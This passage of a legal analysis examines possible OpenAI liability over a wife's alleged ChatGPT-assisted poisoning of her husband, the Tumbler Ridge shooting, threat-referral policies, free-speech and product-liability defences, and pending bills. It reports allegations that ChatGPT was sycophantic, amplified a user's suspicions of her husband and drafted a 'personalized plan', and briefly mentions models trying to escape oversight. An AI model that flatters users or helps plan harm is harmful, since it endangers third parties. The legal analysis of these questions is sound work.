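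Cheryl Gates's alleged messages might not meet that test. Her husband was easy to identify, but none of the exchanges quoted in public is an open threat, and in the one about the toxic plant, she presented herself as the potential victim. James Gates's claim would also be weak if the judge applied North Carolina law to this issue. In *Gregory v. Kilbride* (2002), that state's Court of Appeals said North Carolina does not recognise a psychiatrist's duty to warn third parties, and a judge would be unlikely to expect more of a software company.

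A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell few others, and OpenAI has an exact record of what they said, while a therapist relies on notes and memory. OpenAI can also cut off a user's access immediately. It has announced that it looks for users who are planning violence and may report them, so it cannot easily argue that reporting is unrelated to its business.

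The differences are at least as important. A therapist meets the patient, asks follow-up questions, and can start the process of committing a dangerous person to hospital, while an OpenAI reviewer reads text from a stranger. Courts can ask what a competent therapist would have noticed, but people who review chat logs have no comparable professional standards. A therapist also has dozens of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

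OpenAI's monitoring could create a duty in another way, because someone who volunteers to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. But generally, the careless effort must have increased the danger, or someone must have relied on it. James Gates could not have relied on monitoring of conversations he didn't know about.

A court would have the best reason to extend *Tarasoff* if trained employees had read the messages and discussed calling the police, as reportedly happened before a mass shooting in Canada.

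### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to the police account in Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, she shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school, and then herself. The Standard reports that another 27 people were injured.

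OpenAI had banned her eight months earlier, after she described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account to human reviewers. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police, and some reportedly saw signs of real-world violence in what she had written. OpenAI did not contact the police until after the attack.

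OpenAI says her messages did not meet its threshold. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). The word "imminent" mattered a great deal, because a plan can be credible for months before anyone carries it out, and this attack came eight months after the ban. California's rule for therapists does not require a threat to be imminent. A serious threat against an identifiable person is enough, even if the patient gives no date.

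Accounts differ on who decided against a referral to the police. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that the employees made the decision after their debate, while The Decoder attributes it to management. According to Bot Mutiny, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal for this claim. A mistake by reviewers might be ordinary carelessness, but if executives overruled their own experts, the case for punitive damages would be stronger and Altman might be personally liable.

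Outsiders can't yet judge whether a careful reviewer would have called the police, because the messages are not public. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page the law firm used to seek clients, states that OpenAI "potentially knew about the shooting before it happened". That goes beyond the evidence, because OpenAI knew about violent conversations, but nobody has shown publicly that they mentioned the school or a date.

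It is also uncertain what a report to the police would have achieved. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an article from a Canadian policy institute, notes that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. Officers had answered several mental health calls at her home, doctors had hospitalised her involuntarily more than once, and police had seized guns from the household, though their lawful owner later petitioned to get them back. OpenAI can argue that its information would have added little, while the families can reply that the police lacked her conversations about gun violence when they considered the danger in that house.

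The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the police named her, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may lose track of them.

Altman later sent the town a letter saying "I believe an apology is necessary", Fortune reported in April 2026. This apology is not an admission that OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police. The plaintiffs can make more use of O'Leary's statement that, under its revised rules, OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if the account were discovered now.

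OpenAI will object that courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove carelessness by pointing to safety improvements made after an injury, but that objection covers only changes made after the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which places at least part of the revision before February. If the looser criteria were already in force, the plaintiffs can ask why nobody applied them to accounts that OpenAI had recently banned for violence. According to Global News, the company did not answer when reporters asked exactly when it made the changes.

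Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed several lawsuits in federal court in California on 2 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counted 37 claims after 30 new plaintiffs joined. By early December, no ruling had become public on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

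British Columbia sued separately on 21 September. It wants damages for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province faces an extra obstacle because American courts often bar governments from recovering the cost of public services from a wrongdoer. But it may obtain the chat history through the lawsuit. OpenAI had refused to share that history with the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

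In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's employees read Van Rootselaar's messages, but there is no public report that she named a victim, which would be a serious weakness in the plaintiffs' case under *Thompson*. James Gates has the opposite problem. Cheryl Gates allegedly wrote about one man for months, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI read her messages in time. Doe says she can prove both that the victim was identified and that OpenAI knew of the threat, because she reported her stalker to the company herself.

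### OpenAI's rules on calling the police

OpenAI described its practice in August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, a post about users in distress. According to the post, software sent conversations by users who were planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". OpenAI said that, to respect users' privacy, it did not refer those who threatened only themselves.

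OpenAI loosened the criteria before late February 2026. O'Leary explained that a user could pose an imminent risk without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. Reviewers could now take this into account, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who come back.

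On 28 April the company published a fuller account of the process in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

1. Automated systems look for signs of violence in what users write and how they behave.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged material in context and dismiss it, ban the user, or escalate the case.
3. A small number of cases receive a deeper investigation using structured criteria.
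4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The wording changed from "may refer" to "we notify", which reads more like a commitment. Plaintiffs will quote it, although a policy from April 2026 cannot show what OpenAI promised in the summer of 2025. The company also kept the word "imminent", so a reviewer could still pass over a serious plan with no date.

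On 30 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026), and there was no baseline to compare the number with (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number could reflect careful selection or a system that misses most threats. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many conversations the software flagged, how many a person read, and how often the police found a real danger.

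In the same announcement, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. OpenAI also said it was working on ways to intervene earlier when a user fixates on seriously harming someone, including letting ChatGPT end the chat. It plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

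At least one referral seems to have worked as intended. The South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted places she often went and described waiting for her in a gym car park. OpenAI reviewed the messages and told the FBI, which passed the information to local police. The man pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he did not own the guns he had claimed to have, so it is uncertain whether the referral prevented a killing.

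That user gave a target, a method and a deadline, but Cheryl Gates allegedly gave an innocent reason for each question. A reviewer would have had to infer a plan from her questions.

None of these policies includes a promise to warn the intended victim. The reason may be partly legal. A federal privacy law lets communications companies volunteer the contents of messages to the authorities in a life-threatening emergency, but it has no matching exception for telling the person in danger. It is unsettled whether the law covers chatbots. Another reason is practical, since a warning could endanger the user. If OpenAI had believed Cheryl Gates's story about the plant, contacting her husband would have meant alerting a man who she said might poison her. Calling the police would usually be safer, because officers can find out who is in danger from whom.

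OpenAI handles police requests under a separate policy for government requests, OpenAI (2026). The policy requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company hands over what an American user wrote, except in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. The company may therefore have given records to detectives in Charlotte because they had a warrant, in which case the disclosure would not show whether it had spotted a danger on its own.

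### What OpenAI knew about Cheryl Gates's account

OpenAI's statement in the Daily Pioneer gives no date for the ban or for its first contact with the investigators, so it is unknown whether either came before Cheryl Gates's arrest on 10 October 2025.

The detective's affidavit already relied on ChatGPT records when officers arrested her, and police had precise dates for the start and end of her alleged research, so they had probably obtained account data by then. But they could have taken it from one of her devices or from material James Gates gave them. Even if OpenAI supplied it, the company may only have been answering a demand.

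The review system was already in place when the alleged poison research began. OpenAI's staff had examined Van Rootselaar's account a month earlier, in June 2025. The company therefore had some means of noticing a dangerous user that summer, though it can say that nothing in these conversations triggered an alert.

If no alert went off, the middle position does not help James Gates's case. If a reviewer read the messages in July and closed the file, his case would look much more like Tumbler Ridge, and it would also have an identifiable victim. If the software flagged the account but nobody looked at it until the police called, the case would be hardest to decide, because OpenAI would have had the information without anyone at the company knowing it.

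OpenAI would also have had little time to detect, review and report a threat before the first alleged poisoning on 12 July, because the alleged research began only four days earlier and the threat may not yet have been visible. The second alleged poisoning came more than five weeks later, which would have left more time for a warning. The internal record of flags and reviews on her account may therefore be more useful to James Gates than any other document OpenAI has.

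### Why most alerts would be false

A duty based on knowledge would require OpenAI to pick out a few dangerous people from an enormous number of harmless ones. Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many harmless people. The figures below are illustrative because the real ones are not public.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, are planning violence. A detector catches 90% of those 1,000 people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

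| | Planning violence | Not planning violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged user is really planning violence is the number of true flags divided by all flags:

900 ÷ 1,000,899 ≈ 0.0009, or about 0.09%

So only about one flag in 1,100 is correct, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When real threats are very rare, even a tiny error rate among harmless users produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

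A sensible company would have people check the million flagged names before sending any to the police. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real planners and wrongly escalated 1% of the others, they would pass on 810 dangerous users and about 10,000 harmless ones. About one referral in 13 would be right, which is a large improvement, but police would still be visiting some 10,000 people who had planned nothing.

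At ten minutes each, a million flags would take about 90 full-time reviewers a year to read, and a company of OpenAI's size could afford to hire them. Yet Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it must read. If that is right, OpenAI could reduce delays by hiring more reviewers, and a court might reasonably ask why it had not.

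Human reviewers are good at correcting some kinds of error. They can see that a threat is a line from a novel or a joke between friends, read the rest of a long conversation to understand an ambiguous message, and ask a psychologist for advice. But they never see the 100 dangerous users the software missed, and they cannot check what a user says about life outside the chat, such as Cheryl Gates's alleged fear that her husband might poison her.

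The other drawback is the loss of privacy. In the example, strangers would read the conversations of almost a million innocent people, many of whom would have written about rage, abuse or fear because they thought nobody would see it. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that OpenAI's disclosure of its practice in 2025 drew a furious reaction. Justice Clark raised a similar worry about therapy in his *Tarasoff* dissent. He argued that patients who expect a therapist to report them may avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, and that the public may end up less safe as a result. A user who hides such thoughts from ChatGPT also loses any chance that it would calm them down or suggest getting help.

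The base rate also makes it harder to decide what should legally count as knowledge. If a software flag counted, OpenAI would "know" of about a million threats in the example, nearly all of them false alarms. If only a human reading counted, the company could reduce its liability by employing fewer readers. A court could avoid both results by requiring OpenAI to handle flags with reasonable care. But it would then be judging the design and staffing of the whole monitoring system, which is close to imposing the general duty that the middle position was meant to avoid.

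The middle position therefore works best when employees have read a serious threat or a potential victim has reported one. False alarms matter much less in these cases because someone has already singled out the threat, and calling the police takes little effort.

### Bills on reporting threats

Legislatures could decide when a company has to make that call. After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's government considered requiring AI companies to report suspected imminent violence, according to The Logic. The bill it introduced, C-34 or the Safe Social Media Act, requires less. Chatbot companies would have to publish digital safety plans describing any procedures they have for alerting the police to a risk of death or serious harm, and disclose how often they use them, according to *Bill C-34*, a summary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault.

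The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* notes that section 58(1) asks for a company's criteria for reports to the police only "if any exist". A company that never called the police could therefore comply by saying so. Even so, according to the article, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, companies can be expected to treat the section as encouragement to hand over private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. That is plausible, since few companies would want to publish a plan that lacks a procedure for contacting the police.

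The bill would also require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that on 5 December 2026 the bill was still before a House of Commons committee with one day of public testimony left, and that members were due to consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it could still add a duty to report.

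Canadian experts were wary of such a duty from the start. In The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, said that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". She also told 620 CKRM that a legal minimum would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, a law passed before the shooting might not have changed the outcome, because Van Rootselaar's messages would have fallen below the legal threshold too. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued that forcing companies to monitor and report private conversations would raise problems under Canada's Charter of Rights, and that regulators should focus on how companies design chatbots.

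California's AB 1988 would apply to chatbot users who express an intent to harm themselves or others. After the first such message, the chatbot would show a warning and a crisis line number. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop responding until a person had reviewed the conversation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026). The bill, as the committee described it, allows an operator's policy to include notifying the authorities but does not require notification. The Assembly took up the bill on 21 May, according to CalMatters' *AB 1988*, but what happened to it afterward is unclear.

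The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill in Congress from Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would not help either, because it concerns dangerous behaviour by AI systems rather than threats made by their users. It would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to escape human oversight, PYMNTS reported.

Congress has a closer precedent in the law on child sexual abuse material. Online services must report such material once they have actual knowledge of it, but they do not have to search for it. A similar rule for threats would write the middle position into statute. It would be harder to apply, because an illegal image can usually be recognised on its own, while the meaning of a threat depends on who wrote it and why.

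The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would stop companies from giving law enforcement access to chats without a proper warrant. A legislature that adopted it would have to decide whether to allow emergency reports like the one in Florida, where OpenAI went to the FBI before the police had an investigation in which they could seek a warrant.

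## Whether chatbot answers are a product or protected speech

The argument about duty matters only if a court can hold OpenAI liable for what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would defeat James Gates's strict liability claims but not his negligence claims. It can also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers the chatbot's answers, which could defeat almost all of his claims.

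The First Amendment restrains only the government, but a court uses government power when it orders a speaker to pay damages. The US Supreme Court settled this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it threw out a $500,000 libel award to an Alabama official.

Both arguments are mainly about law, so OpenAI can make them in a demurrer. If the judge accepts them, Gates could lose even if every screenshot is genuine and his wife poisoned him.

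OpenAI could also file a motion under California's anti-SLAPP law, which allows early dismissal of claims arising from speech on a public issue. OpenAI would first have to show that the law covers Gates's claims. He would have a good chance of defeating the motion at that step, because a private conversation about one couple's marriage is hard to describe as speech on a public issue. If the motion got past that step, Gates would need evidence that he could win, and his lack of medical records would hurt him much earlier in the case than it otherwise would.

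### The case for treating answers as speech

In 1988 two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat. The book was wrong, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher for selling a defective product and for failing to check the text. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected both claims. It held that the paper and binding of a book can be a product but the ideas in it cannot, and that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate.

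In *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, an article for the free speech group FIRE, Tone (2026) argues that the same reasoning protects chatbot answers. Unlike a newspaper, an AI company cannot read every sentence before publishing it, so a company that feared lawsuits might stop its chatbot from discussing whole subjects. Tone also compares a chatbot's answer to advice from a stranger, which an adult is free to ignore.

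Both comparisons work better against a user's claim than against Gates's, because Gates never saw the chatbot's advice. The mushroom hunters chose to trust a book, and someone who takes a stranger's bad advice had the chance to reject it.

Gates can also argue that his case differs from *Winter* because the publisher hadn't written the mushroom guide, whereas OpenAI's own model composed the answers. The Ninth Circuit distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. It added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. ChatGPT resembles a tool when it does a calculation and a book when it explains history, so the comparison could support either side. In any case, the decision doesn't bind a California state court.

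OpenAI's other main precedent is *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, after he spoke at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless the words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

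Gates would struggle to meet that test. ChatGPT doesn't urge his wife to do anything immediately in any of the publicly quoted exchanges, and the alleged research lasted almost three months. He would also have to show that OpenAI directed the words towards a crime, even though its rules forbid using ChatGPT to hurt people.

Like Gates, the plaintiff in *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981) sued over material that had allegedly influenced someone else. A group of young people had attacked her when she was nine, a few days after NBC broadcast a film containing a similar attack. California's Court of Appeal applied *Brandenburg* and ruled for NBC because the film had not incited anyone to violence.

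Gates can respond with *Weirum*, the case about the radio contest that sent teenagers racing along a freeway. The station, KHJ, also raised the First Amendment, and Justice Mosk rejected the argument in a few lines because free speech does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. The court in *Olivia N.* distinguished *Weirum* because KHJ had urged its listeners to act, while NBC had only shown its viewers a film. Tailored advice about a real husband seems closer to the contest than to the film. But Gates still needs messages that encouraged his wife to act, and messages that only answered her questions may not be enough.

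### The murder manual

The precedent that looks most like Gates's case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry, who followed instructions in *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin had sold him by mail. The victims' families, who had nothing to do with the book, sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

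A trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg*, but a federal appeals court reversed. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy of crime but not detailed help with committing one. A person who helps plan a murder can be liable even if he helped only by talking.

However, Paladin had made an unusual concession to get a quick ruling on the First Amendment. It agreed that the court could assume it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and it accepted that it had assisted Perry. Luttig thought the Constitution might well protect a publisher who merely knew, or could have foreseen, that someone would misuse its information.

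OpenAI will not concede this. Gates accuses the company of valuing engagement over safety, not of wanting users to commit murder. He could argue that the chatbot itself was trying to help his wife, but software has no legal intent of its own, and a court would be reluctant to treat a model's replies as proof of what the company wanted.

Luttig also held that, even without the concession, a jury could infer Paladin's intent from the book, which had little use except to murderers, and from the way Paladin marketed it. This reasoning doesn't help Gates much, because most uses of ChatGPT are harmless. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the manual, so no jury decided what the publisher had intended.

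A less famous decision, *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), may be more useful to Gates. The sons of a murdered man sued a magazine that had run a classified ad from a gunman for hire, whom their father's business partner then hired. Another federal appeals court upheld a negligence verdict against the magazine without requiring any intent to help a killer. The court found it sufficient that the ad, on its face, would have alerted a careful publisher to a clear danger. Gates could argue that his wife's conversations, read together, were just as plainly dangerous.

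OpenAI would say that the magazine's staff could read the advertisement before printing it, whereas nobody at OpenAI read ChatGPT's replies before ChatGPT sent them. Advertisements also get weaker constitutional protection than other speech. Still, *Braun* shows that the First Amendment does not always require a victim to prove intent.

Even Tone accepts that companies have a weaker legal position when an AI system coaches someone through a specific crime. But he argues that a company whose model can discuss any subject has less reason to foresee a particular attack than the publisher of a guide to carrying it out. That is a fair point about liability for a single answer, but it is less convincing if OpenAI knew its model tended to encourage hostile users, because Gates would then be complaining about a pattern the company could have corrected.

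### *Garcia* and the rulings since

The most important ruling on chatbots is still *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, an app on which a language model plays fictional and famous people. Garcia sued the app's maker, the company's founders, and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case.

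AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* recounts that the company argued courts had consistently dismissed such claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive information.

On 21 May 2025, Conway let most of the case continue. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 opinion whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to a language model.

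Conway held only that the company had not yet shown that chatbot answers are protected. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found even this indefensible, because stringing words together is speech. He thought the judge could reasonably have asked who was speaking, but not whether there was any speech.

Goldman seems right about that, and a California judge may well agree. But Gates doesn't need to win the point, because the murder manual and the advertisement were both speech and their publishers were still exposed to liability. He would do better to argue that the First Amendment allows a claim over this kind of speech than that ChatGPT's sentences are not speech.

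Conway held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. She relied partly on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver who was allegedly distracted by the app, so the ruling helped someone who was not using it. In California, *Elmore* would similarly let Gates sue as a bystander if ChatGPT counts as a product.

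No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal at that stage, and Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* predicted more cases, partly because many law firms were building practices around them.

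The later relevant rulings mostly concern social media. In March 2026 plaintiffs won two verdicts against Meta, including one for $6 million, half of it punitive damages, by challenging the design of its services instead of the posts on them. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* predicts that plaintiffs will use the same strategy against OpenAI. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* describes a post-trial ruling in which a court held that the Supreme Court had not decided whether the First Amendment blocks liability for harmful design features. Meta said it expected to win on appeal.

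In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. This helps Gates only a little, because those algorithms choose among other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT generates the text itself.

AI companies still dispute that chatbots are products. In a May 2026 motion in a case over a user's suicide, Google argued that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI says in the coordinated California cases that ChatGPT is a service. As of the start of December 2026, there was no public ruling in those cases on the product question or the First Amendment, and none in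 the Joshi case on OpenAI's free speech defence.

California's trial courts have no settled answer to this question. In *Jacobs v. Meta Platforms* (2023), one of them said Facebook was more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product by itself. The federal judge handling the social media addiction cases has instead looked at what each feature does, which McGuireWoods describes as a test of functionality rather than tangibility. If the San Francisco court adopted that approach, it could decide separately whether each feature that Gates says was defective is a product, without having to decide whether ChatGPT as a whole is one.

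### Sorting Gates's allegations

The distinction between design and content could therefore decide which parts of the case survive. Design claims concern choices OpenAI made before the conversation, such as how it trained the model and which safeguards it installed, while content claims concern what a particular answer said. The allegations reported in the press divide roughly as follows.

| Allegation | Design or content? | Reason |
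|---|---|---|
| OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety | Design | It concerns decisions made before the conversations |
| ChatGPT amplified his wife's suspicions | Mostly design | It describes a general tendency, but only the replies reveal it |
| ChatGPT failed to detect a plan and stop helping | Mostly design | It concerns a missing safeguard, but one that would have to judge what messages meant |
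| ChatGPT approved of her reason for asking about an autopsy | Content | It concerns one remark in one reply |
| ChatGPT explained the dangers of a toxic plant | Content | Books contain similar information |
| ChatGPT drew up a "personalized plan" | Content | It concerns the text of the plan, though help with a specific crime has weaker protection |

Gates's design claims are harder to separate from content than Garcia's were. In Garcia's case, Conway could point to missing age checks and reporting tools without quoting a conversation. Neither would have made much difference to an adult user whose husband didn't know what she was writing. Gates's main complaint is that the model agreed too much, and showing that requires reading what it wrote.

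Goldman considers the distinction illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and because design choices are a form of expression. Courts have sometimes been sceptical too. One family blamed Netflix's algorithm for recommending *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenager's suicide, to a girl who later killed herself. The judge answered, "Without the content, there would be no claim." OpenAI can make the same argument about every row of the table except perhaps the top one.

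But the distinction is real. If a company trains a model to agree with whatever users say about other people, that choice affects conversations about husbands, bosses and neighbours alike, and the company can change it without banning any fact or opinion. OpenAI made a similar change in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too eager to please. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases already call the problem a "sycophantic design", the National Law Review reports.

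An order to make ChatGPT less flattering would also restrict less speech than an order to stop discussing poisonous plants. Gates's sycophancy claim is therefore probably the design claim most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. It may also be the hardest to connect to an injury, because agreeing with someone's suspicions does not tell her how to hurt anybody.

Gates could strengthen the design case by focusing on features that work the same way whatever the subject. One example is ChatGPT's memory, which lets it use information from earlier conversations. The family of Adam Raine, the teenage user in the *Raine* case, has attacked that feature. If memory helped the chatbot build a one-sided picture of Gates, he could describe the defect without asking the judge to ban any particular sentence.

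The design label matters less for the alleged plan, because a step-by-step plan to kill a particular man is very different from a mushroom guide. If the messages contain the plan that Law360 describes, Gates can argue under *Rice* that they were assistance with a crime. He would still have to address OpenAI's intent, so he has good reason to plead the plan both as bad content and as evidence of a defective safeguard.

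### Section 230

OpenAI might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a threat on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the author but not Facebook. The law would apply even though Gates sued in state court under state law.

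The dispute is over who provides a chatbot's answers. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI built the model that wrote the replies, so it appears to be at least partly responsible for them. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much in a non-binding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, saying that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting or arranging other people's material.

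A language model learns from text that other people wrote and responds to what the user types, so one could argue instead that ChatGPT reorganises information from those sources, as a search engine does when it shows an extract from a page. This is plausible if the chatbot repeats a web page about a plant almost word for word, but much less so if it assesses a woman's complaints about her husband, because no other author wrote that assessment.

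According to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026), the ruling in *Bouck* let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content. The judge was deciding only whether the allegations were sufficient, and other courts need not follow the decision. A claim about design may avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned the same Speed Filter as *Maynard*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Snap from a claim that it had designed a dangerous product.

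Relying on Section 230 could also undermine a free speech defence. OpenAI would have to say that the answers came from somebody else, which weakens any claim that they express the company's own views. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression and therefore denied it Section 230 protection. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies avoided this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech, which didn't require it to say who the speaker was.

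Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI. OpenAI's lawyers can still use it as a defense, but Gates's lawyers would quote him.

Gates has a similar difficulty. He needs to treat ChatGPT's words as OpenAI's conduct to show that the company acted rather than merely failed to intervene. If he then follows *Garcia* and says that no person chose those words, OpenAI will ask how they can be the company's act but nobody's speech. He can avoid the contradiction by accepting that they are OpenAI's words and arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect them.

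### Statutes that could settle the question

The EU has settled part of the question through its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly covers software and makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Any natural person who is injured can claim, so a non-user has the same right as a customer. The producer cannot reduce its liability to the victim because another person's act also contributed to the harm. A European in Gates's position would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury, although courts can presume either in some technically complex cases.

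The directive keeps the distinction between products and ideas. Under its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's top court took the same view of the old rules in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. The victim would reply that the model producing it is software, so European judges may make much the same distinction as Conway.

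EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Versions of ChatGPT released earlier fall under the previous rules, unless OpenAI later changes them so substantially that they count as new products. Gates cannot rely on the directive because his alleged injuries happened in North Carolina in 2025.

California's AB 316 is already in force but is narrower. It stops companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but it creates no new right to sue and does not classify AI as a product. It refers to harm to "the plaintiff" without distinguishing users from others, so Gates could rely on it if the judge applies it to events in 2025.

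S. 2937, the bill to apply product liability law to AI systems, is the proposal that would change the most for American plaintiffs. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025 as the AI LEAD Act. Bloomberg Government describes the people it would help as "victims of chatbot harms", which is broad enough to include someone injured by a user. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and is not law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

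Even if the Act passed, OpenAI could still raise a First Amendment defense, because Congress can define a chatbot as a product but cannot remove constitutional protection for its answers. The Act would make it easier for Gates to bring a strict liability claim over GPT-4o's design, and might also exempt future plaintiffs from North Carolina's ban on such claims. It would help less if a plaintiff's case rested entirely on the content of an answer.

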